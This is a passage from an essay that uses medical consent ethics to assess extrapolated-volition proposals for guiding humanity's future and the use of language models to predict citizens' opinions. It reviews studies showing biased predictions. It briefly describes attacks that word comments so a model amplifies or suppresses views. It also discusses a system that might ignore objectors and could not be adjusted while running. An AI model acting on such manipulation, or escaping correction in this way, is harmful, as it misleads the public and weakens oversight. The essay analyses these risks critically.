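Ms. P can refuse dialysis whatever anyone else wants because the decision is hers alone, but no citizen has that power over a decision that affects everybody. If each of eight billion people could veto any plan for humanity's future, at least one person would veto each plan, including doing nothing. The first step of the argument comes from decisions that belong to one person, so it can't be applied unchanged to decisions about humanity's future.

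Public health already includes joint decisions of this kind. Residents are entitled to take part in deciding whether their town adds fluoride to its water, but the town may add it even if some of them object. That decision does not permit a dentist to treat the objectors' teeth without their agreement.

A prediction could still deprive people of their part in a joint decision. Suppose a flawless model predicts that 60% of a country would vote for a plan and 40% against, and the government cancels the referendum and goes ahead. The outcome is the same, and nobody has lost a veto. But the 40% have lost the chance to vote and to try to persuade the others. They also have to take the government's word that they would have been outvoted. These losses are smaller than being treated against one's will, and most democracies accept some of them when they let elected representatives decide. But voters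 choose those representatives and can remove them, and they would not have chosen the model.

For joint decisions, then, the medical argument supports a right to a say, which people could exercise through representatives. It supports a right to refuse only where a civilizational choice intrudes on individual lives, as some would. Yudkowsky's examples of future developments that might horrify us include everyone having their mind transferred to a computer "whether they like it or not". Even if 95% of people agreed to this, or were predicted to agree, they could not consent for the other 5%.

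Yudkowsky would not build a list of rights into the system to prevent this, because he thinks that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He expects that humanity's extrapolated volition would add such a list itself. The risk of error is a good reason for caution about long lists, but a weak reason to omit a right to refuse changes to one's own body and mind. People who used that right to turn down a beneficial change could usually accept it later, but without the right, people who would have refused a change might never get their old lives back.

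### Whether anyone understands the questions

The second step of the argument is that most adults have capacity. But capacity depends on the decision, and a woman who can decide about dialysis may be unable to decide what should happen to distant galaxies. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a modern computer scientist who has a question about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical simulation. Most people alive today may understand the questions that matter for humanity's future as little as the hunter-gatherer would understand the simulation. If so, they lack capacity for those questions, and the rule would permit predicting what they would want.

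A doctor would first divide the question into parts. Fred cannot write the code, but Yudkowsky himself notes that Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even if he has never seen one. Modern adults can also say whether they want to remain biological, whether some decisions should wait, and who should make them.

Doctors also meet ignorance with information. A patient who has never heard of dialysis needs an explanation before anyone can conclude that she lacks capacity. Yudkowsky grades extrapolated wishes by their distance from the person's present self:

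- **Short distance:** the person would readily agree once someone explained the wish.
- **Medium distance:** the person would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious.
- **Long distance:** the person could not make sense of the wish at all.

Under the medical standard, wishes at short and medium distance do not justify deciding for people, because people could reach those wishes themselves with explanation or education. In practice, educating several billion people would take years and work unevenly, but the same is true of much that societies do before important decisions.

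Yudkowsky thinks the system should neither argue with people nor show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies and ask it what they would conclude. This is a reasonable fear, and the medical co-pilot raised a similar one. But a doctor who worried about influencing a patient would still explain the treatment to her. MacAskill's version seems closer to good practice, since AI systems would offer arguments for people to judge.

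Yudkowsky also objects to direct voting on the grounds that people's decisions do not match their volitions. In medicine this would count as unwise choice, which does not prove incapacity. He is consistent with medicine, however, in disliking the idea of giving wiser people's volitions more weight, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement".

A different version of the objection concerns humanity as a group. *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes Ord's claim that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. He may be right, but a group can decide badly even if all its members have capacity. Four competent siblings may be unable to agree on whether to sell their parents' house, and a court that settled the dispute would still hear from each of them. The siblings need better procedures, or perhaps an arbitrator, but their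 disagreement is no reason to predict their views when they can be asked.

These replies do not cover every case, because the information people would need to have capacity may sometimes not exist. A surgeon can tell a patient roughly how often an operation succeeds because others have had it, but nobody can say what it would be like to live in a civilization that has never existed. The required level of capacity also tends to rise with the stakes, which are very high here. When people's wishes concern the distant future, it might be that no amount of support would give them the capacity required.

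Even if nobody understands a question about humanity's future, letting a model answer it differs from medical substitution. A surrogate normally has the capacity that the patient lacks, but here the people who design the model would not understand the question either. They might reply that a superintelligent AI would. However, doctors usually know far more than their patients about the consequences of treatment, and this gives them no authority over patients who can decide.

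The assessor in a hospital should also have nothing to gain from a finding of incapacity. But anyone who declared humanity incapable of deciding its future would probably have a model ready to make the decision. Bostrom expects that some people would try to increase their own share of the future by arguing that other people's preferences are too bad to include. They could also try to do this by claiming that others are incapable of deciding.

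There is also less to predict when the imagined person is far removed from the real one. The Massachusetts judges had to invent a competent Joseph Saikewicz, and much of any model of the Fred who designs an AI would also be invented. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. His solution is for the system to leave options open wherever the extrapolations diverge. That is sensible, but the model may then give no help on the questions where people need it most.

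### Guiding a system without giving consent

Yudkowsky could answer that the argument does not apply, because the model is not supposed to consent on anyone's behalf. He calls it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what solution people want. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or nothing. The system would shut down if the answer was nothing, or if it predicted that people would not want a machine to predict them. He says the result would have no moral authority, and that nobody would have to change their opinions to agree with it.

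Predictions often guide action without replacing consent. A hospital pharmacist may use a forecast of what patients will accept to order next week's drugs. This wrongs nobody, because each patient can still refuse. Ms. P's doctor may prepare the dialysis machine before he talks to her. Under the argument from medicine, then, an AI may still use a model of people's wishes to draft plans, set defaults that people can change, or avoid doing things they would obviously hate.

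Whether the model replaces consent depends on what happens when real people disagree with it, and the 2004 text supports both answers. Yudkowsky says that people's present decisions carry some weight and that the rules will change if they scream. But a prediction that they would later be horrified can outweigh those decisions, and he thinks complete silence might be a suitable response to someone who objects to what the system does. The programmers could switch the system off before a final, irrevocable step, but they could not adjust it while it was running. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor may not weigh a patient's refusal against his forecast of her regret.

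A vote on the model's plan before the system acted would largely answer the argument, because the model would only be making a proposal that people could accept or reject. A single Last Judge could catch a disastrous error but would be a weak substitute for a vote, since one person can't give permission for everyone else, just as one patient can't consent for the whole ward.

Yudkowsky raises a serious worry about any such check, which is whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and might have forbidden it if they could. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Medicine offers little help here, because Ms. P's refusal mainly affects Ms. P, while a refusal in 1800 would have denied millions of other people their freedom. Asking everyone in 1800, including the enslaved people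 who had no vote, might have produced a different answer, but it would still have left out people not yet born.

People could also choose in advance to let the model decide, as Ms. P may tell her doctor to follow a predictor. But she would give up only her own choice, while a majority that voted to run the model would also give up other people's say. The voters' expectations would matter too. Bostrom suggests that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both support extrapolated volition, because each believes that better-informed people would agree with him. They cannot both be right. If two patients agreed to the same operation while expecting opposite results, a conscientious surgeon would correct at least one of them before operating. The voters should therefore consider whether they would still accept the procedure if its outcome went against their views.

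### People who cannot be asked

The argument protects people who can answer, but many of those a civilizational choice would affect cannot, and they are the nearest equivalent to incapacitated patients. Bostrom asks whether the model should include fetuses, people with severe dementia or in vegetative states, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. One option he describes is to start with the adults alive when the AI is created and use their extrapolated volition to decide whom to add.

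Medicine would treat these groups differently, because patients who never had capacity are a challenge to substituted judgment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* notes. A woman with advanced dementia once had values, so a prediction based on them can describe something real. The dead also had values, and many left plenty of evidence of them, but they have much less at stake than anyone who will have to live with the decision.

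Future people have no values yet, and the values they develop will depend partly on what we choose. Suppose one policy would lead to a civilization of small farming villages and another to a civilization of enormous cities, and that 95% of the people in each would be glad of the choice that produced it. A perfect prediction of their approval would support both policies equally. Wilkinson and colleagues placed predictions of a child's adult preferences under the best-interests standard for a similar reason, and that seems right for future people as well. We can be fairly sure that they will need food, safety and freedom from severe pain, and that they will want some choices left to them. More specific predictions are likely to reflect our own tastes.

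**Young children** can answer later. A five-year-old will be an adult in thirteen years, so a decision that can wait that long could include her. But more children are always being born, so waiting cannot include them all, and adults will have to decide some things for them. Yudkowsky uses a six-month-old to show why simple extrapolation is the wrong method. The infant does not want to become an adult human being, and a system that extrapolated only from the infant's own wishes might turn it into something very strange. He would instead base decisions about how infants should develop on the extrapolated wishes of humanity as a whole. Parents and doctors reach a similar result more directly, by asking what is good for the child and trying to keep her later choices open.

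**Animals** have never had views about civilization and will never be able to tell us what they want. A cow that understood politics would be a different creature, so her wishes could not stand in for the actual cow's. But animals do feel pain and enjoyment, and a best-interests test as narrow as the one in *Conroy* could take account of both. Finding a suitable surrogate is difficult because humans eat animals and experiment on them, a conflict of interest that would concern any hospital. Bostrom notes that if the system acts only where people's extrapolated volitions broadly agree, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds. Medicine usually handles conflicts of interest by appointing an independent advocate, but every available advocate would be human or a machine built by humans.

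The best-interests standard therefore fits most of these cases better than predicting preferences does, but it brings back the problem indirect normativity was meant to avoid. Somebody has to decide what is good for future people and animals, and they may be badly wrong. Using a narrow list of basic interests reduces that risk but does not remove it.

### Urgent choices and emergency care

Some decisions about humanity's future may have to be made before a debate or vote is possible. Yudkowsky calls the help he has in mind "emergency first aid" for human civilization. He guesses that people would want the system to prevent disasters, but not to do humanity's work or decide their futures for them. Ord's strategy also puts safety first and reflection afterwards.

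Emergency treatment without consent is acceptable partly because it usually leaves the patient able to decide later. Similar reasoning would support stopping the release of an engineered virus, because there would be little time and people would have to survive to make any later choices. It would not support permanently fixing the values by which humanity settles other galaxies. If humanity lasts a billion years, MacAskill's ten thousand years of debate would take up the same share of its future as seven hours of an eighty-year life. An authority that fixed those values during an emergency would be making a permanent decision that could have waited, like the Canadian surgeon who tied a woman's fallopian tubes instead of waiting for her to wake up.

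The comparison also limits what an emergency can justify. The medical exception mainly covers patients who cannot respond, whereas humanity, like Ms B, would be able to refuse. Because the decision is joint, a refusal by some people would also endanger others, which gives an authority more reason to act than a doctor has. But the authority should act on a prediction only if there is too little time to ask people, and it should ask them as soon as there is time. A five-year emergency, for example, would allow time for several votes.

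Keeping options open is less neutral for humanity than for most patients. Some people who prioritize preventing suffering argue that the worst futures would probably come from events nobody controls, and seldom from a mistaken choice after careful reflection. In their view, ensuring humanity's survival does not by itself preserve the option they care about most, avoiding those futures. They are a little like a patient who fears months on a ventilator more than death, except that their refusal would also decide for everyone else.

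The long reflection also differs from waiting for a patient to wake up. Ms. P would get her own decision back, whereas people alive today would mostly be leaving theirs to descendants, whose values may be very different. People today might gladly accept that, but someone should ask them. Some authority would also have to keep the options open for ten thousand years, longer than any government has lasted, by stopping any group from settling other planets or building its own superhuman AI. Setting up that authority would itself be a civilizational choice, which people would have to make before the reflection began.

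## What predicted opinions can add when whole populations are consulted

Asking billions of people about humanity's future would be slow and expensive, so a government or an AI company might be tempted to consult models of them instead. Researchers have tried this with elections and ordinary policy questions. A program writes a short profile of each person, prompts a language model to predict how that person would vote, and adds up the answers. Because the model's output can vary, the program may repeat the prompt several times for each person and keep the most common answer.

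### How errors add up

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a plan, with 550 in favour and 450 against, and a model predicts each vote with the 68% accuracy typical of relatives. If it is equally accurate about both sides, it will correctly identify 374 supporters and mistake 144 opponents for supporters. The predicted share in favour is then 51.8%, a smaller majority than the actual 55%. On average, errors of this kind move the result towards 50% but not past it. With 1,000 people, chance would still reverse the predicted result about one time in nine, but with a million people it almost never would.

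If the model is instead right about 64% of supporters and 73% of opponents, its overall accuracy is still 68%, but predicted support falls to 47.4% and the plan loses. Adding more people does not help, because the model still misclassifies supporters more often than opponents.

| Accuracy about the 550 supporters | Accuracy about the 450 opponents | Overall accuracy | Predicted share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
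| 68% | 68% | 68% | 51.8% |
| 64% | 73% | 68% | 47.4% |
| 80% | 92% | 85% | 47.6% |

The model in the last row is much more accurate than the one in the first, but it gets the result wrong. Bias therefore matters more than average accuracy when predicting a vote. Opposite mistakes about two voters cancel out, so a mediocre predictor may be good enough if its errors are balanced. In medical care, a mistake about Ms. P can still harm her even if the model makes the opposite mistake about another patient.

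### Tests with simulated voters

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, published an early test of whether language models can predict people's political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as their age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time. The models usually did better than assuming that each person picks the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics, so party loyalty alone did not explain their accuracy. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for people without a degree.

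The researchers also tried to estimate from a small sample how popular each proposal was among all 267 volunteers. A 5% sample, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in popularity. Adding predicted choices for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. The test covered only the volunteers, so it does not show that 13 people and a model can represent the opinions of Brazilians in general. Gudiño and colleagues judged that language models were not ready for use in real decisions, partly because some often changed their answer when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

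Newer models have done better on a simpler question, but their errors were biased. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two models to predict how 10,912 American survey respondents had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, based on their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models were right about 85% of the time and came within about 3 points of the overall Democratic share. But both overstated that share by nearly 14 points among Native American respondents, of whom there were only 89.

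The errors about men and women are better established, because those groups are large and the pattern recurred in all three elections. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated it among women, so the predicted gap was about three times the real one. The national total looked accurate because the two errors partly cancelled out, but they would not do so in an electorate made up mostly of men.

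The obvious remedies mostly failed. Repeating the question changed almost nothing, because Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. Telling it not to under-represent the person's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Leaving gender out of the profile cut its largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made its racial errors worse. Accuracy barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that these errors had grown or shrunk.

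Earlier work by Majumdar and others found that models' choices match people's more consistently in aggregate than individually. Qi and colleagues think both findings are right, because random errors cancel out when choices are aggregated but shared errors do not.

### Minority views and unfamiliar questions

Ideology strongly predicts how a person votes, but it predicts their opinion on a particular policy less well. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave language models 640 fictional Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared the models' answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. For the main model, the simulated share choosing a position differed from the surveyed share by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more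 than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. The other five models were no better at predicting the direction.

The simulated citizens also agreed with each other far too much. On one question about the low birth rate, all of them chose the same position, compared with 61% of real respondents. Dickerson and colleagues reduced the same tendency in their kidney dilemmas by fine-tuning models on a small number of human decisions. The fine-tuned models also expressed indecision more often, though still not in the way people do. A consultation that used an uncorrected model would make disagreement look rarer than it is, and might miss a small group that a policy would seriously harm.

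Minority views can also disappear when a program combines people's opinions. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in Britain. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a question such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model drafted a statement they might all accept, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write criticisms, then used these to replace either one participant's criticism or everyone's. The resulting statements scored about as well as those based on the participants' own criticisms.

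Those scores were other models' estimates of how far the participants would agree, and no participant judged the new statements. The test also counts a digital representative as good if it leads to an equally acceptable outcome, even if its text differs from what the person would have written. That makes sense for studying outcomes, but Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the drafting model tended to ignore unusual criticisms. If the model would ignore a lone objector's criticism anyway, a representative that omits it will pass the test. She might still care a great deal that someone had raised the objection, even if it changed nothing.

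People's opinions on questions they have never considered are even harder to predict, because they may not have formed any yet. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens studied and discussed whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built simulated panellists from 498 people's answers to the first survey. The simulations reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. In the team's other simulated debates, 35 to 50% of the participants switched sides, but the groups' final opinions were nearly the same when each participant argued alone, without seeing the others' contributions. The switching may therefore not have been the result of persuasion.

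The poll at least gave the researchers real answers to compare with the predictions. If a government asked a model what people would think about giving legal rights to digital minds, the government could check the prediction only by helping many people think about the question and then asking them. The model's success on familiar questions would be a weak reason to skip that check.

### Four uses of a prediction

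The least risky use of predicted opinions is to prepare a consultation. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes simulated debates as a cheap way to anticipate arguments before engaging real participants, and Jang and colleagues also recommend using models to bring out arguments rather than to represent a public. Organisers could find confusing questions and missing considerations this way. They may not need a simulated debate, since the participants who argued alone justified their views at least as well as those who debated. Organisers might take the model's list of arguments as complete and miss one that only people living beside the reactor would think of. Letting participants add their own questions would reduce this risk.

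A model could also draft people's views for them to correct, much as a personal predictor might draft an advance directive for a patient to edit. This would help someone who cares about clean air and low bills but has no time to read forty energy proposals. The best evidence for this approach comes from Germany, where *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested a language model as a voting adviser. For just under 70% of voters, the model chose the same party as a standard method that compares voters' views with experts' ratings of the parties. Its advice most improved the match between votes and views among people with little formal education or interest in politics. But it recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the standard method did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

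Whether drafts are safe depends on how many people correct them. In the earlier example of a biased model with 68% accuracy, 198 supporters of the plan and about 122 opponents would receive a wrong draft. The plan would regain its majority only if more than about a third of these people corrected their drafts. People with little interest in politics have the most to gain from a draft and are probably the least likely to correct one. Organisers could ask people for a first answer before showing them the draft, as the researchers in Singapore did with their prototype for patients, and could count only confirmed drafts.

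Prediction might also help to find who is missing from a consultation. Suppose tenants are 40% of a town but only 10% of those who answer its consultation on housing, and a model predicts that their support for a plan is 30 points higher than everyone else's. Their underrepresentation would lower the measured support by 9 points, which is a good reason to recruit more tenants. The objection is that models are often least reliable about the people whom consultations miss, and may exaggerate the differences between groups. But if the town uses the prediction only to decide whom to invite, a mistake wastes some effort, and the tenants still answer for themselves. Using predicted answers in place of the missing ones would put the model's error into the result.

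The last use is to let models stand in for people altogether, as a predictor would if it replaced a patient's relatives. Gudiño and colleagues give the main reason for interest in this. An election offers voters a few fixed bundles of policies, but a voter may like one party's plan for hospitals and another's for taxes. A personal model could vote on each proposal separately, so the citizen wouldn't have to study them all.

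Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, accept part of this case. Elected politicians often represent their voters badly, and a personal model might be more faithful. They still want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, for three main reasons:

- **Losers need a reason to accept the result.** Anyone can understand a majority vote and see that they lost, but nobody can properly inspect how a language model arrived at its answer.
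- **Taking part is valuable in itself.** Citizens do not develop civic virtues by handing politics to an AI agent.
- **People change their minds by dealing with opponents.** A model built from an earlier survey treats their preferences as fixed, and they never have to see the matter from the other side.

The second reason is the weakest, because representative democracy also lets most people leave most decisions to someone else. The first is much stronger, but a defender could answer it by publishing the count and letting all citizens inspect and change their own predicted votes. That would help, but it would turn the scheme into a system of drafts, and some people would still never check theirs. Jarrett and colleagues also say they do not advocate digital representatives as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

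Models that read what citizens write are also open to manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied attacks in which someone words a comment to make the model amplify one view or suppress another. Such a comment could distort how the model reports everyone else's opinions, whereas a forged ballot adds only one vote.

Voters have so far shown little enthusiasm for AI politicians. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. But that was a single AI candidate, and people might feel differently if each had a model of their own that they controlled.

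Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about informal uses. Language models could help people find and understand information, translate for citizens who struggle with the national language, and moderate online discussion, all without having to determine what anyone wants.

### Whether billions of people can be asked

Nobody can ask billions of people about everything, but a random sample can estimate what they think. The difficulty of asking everyone therefore does not by itself justify setting these objections aside and letting models answer for people. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The biased model in the first example predicted every vote and was still wrong by nearly 8 points, an error that a random sample of about 160 people would seldom exceed.

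Real samples are worse than this, because some groups are hard to reach or refuse to answer. A model could then help, provided that researchers measure its errors against people who did answer. If they know that it correctly classifies 64% of supporters and 73% of opponents, they can work back from the predicted 47.4% support to the true 55%. But they can get those two figures only by asking people, and the correction fails if those who refuse differ from those who answer.

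A person left out of a poll's sample has no more say than a person whose opinion a model predicts, so polls, like predictions, are better at informing a decision than making one. Polls still have an important advantage over predictions because the people sampled can say that the question is badly framed or that they have changed their minds.

Citizens' assemblies suit questions that few people have thought about. A group chosen largely by lot spends days or weeks hearing evidence and debating before it makes a recommendation. Assemblies are too expensive to hold often, and their members may form views that the public, which has not heard the evidence, does not share. That is a drawback, but an assembly can explain publicly how its members reached their conclusions, and other citizens can challenge them.

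Elected representatives can handle thousands of smaller decisions, and voters can remove them from office. Models could help expose representatives who ignore their voters. Gudiño-Rosero, for example, built models of Swiss parties from individual lawmakers' records to test whether the models would produce a wider range of views than the parties' official statements.

Consultations can also ask less by asking about goals. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions on what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after transplants. A program combined the answers and searched for the policy that best matched them. Judged by the participants' combined priorities, the current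 American policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%. Language models that saw people's answers and explanations predicted their choices no better than a simple weighted sum of the goals.

Nobody had to predict what participants thought about each patient, because the participants had set the aims and left the calculation to the program. In a weighted sum, however, a large enough gain on one goal can always make up for a loss on another. This matters for civilizational choices because people cannot use such a sum to express a flat refusal, such as a refusal to let anyone alter their minds. They would have to state these refusals separately, and the program would have to treat them as fixed limits.

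The reply that people cannot answer everything is strongest for small, easily reversed decisions, where a wrong prediction does little harm and constant voting would exhaust everyone. It is much weaker for civilizational choices, where a mistaken prediction could bind people for centuries. A worldwide vote, with assemblies to prepare it, would be slow and very expensive, but few decisions would need one.
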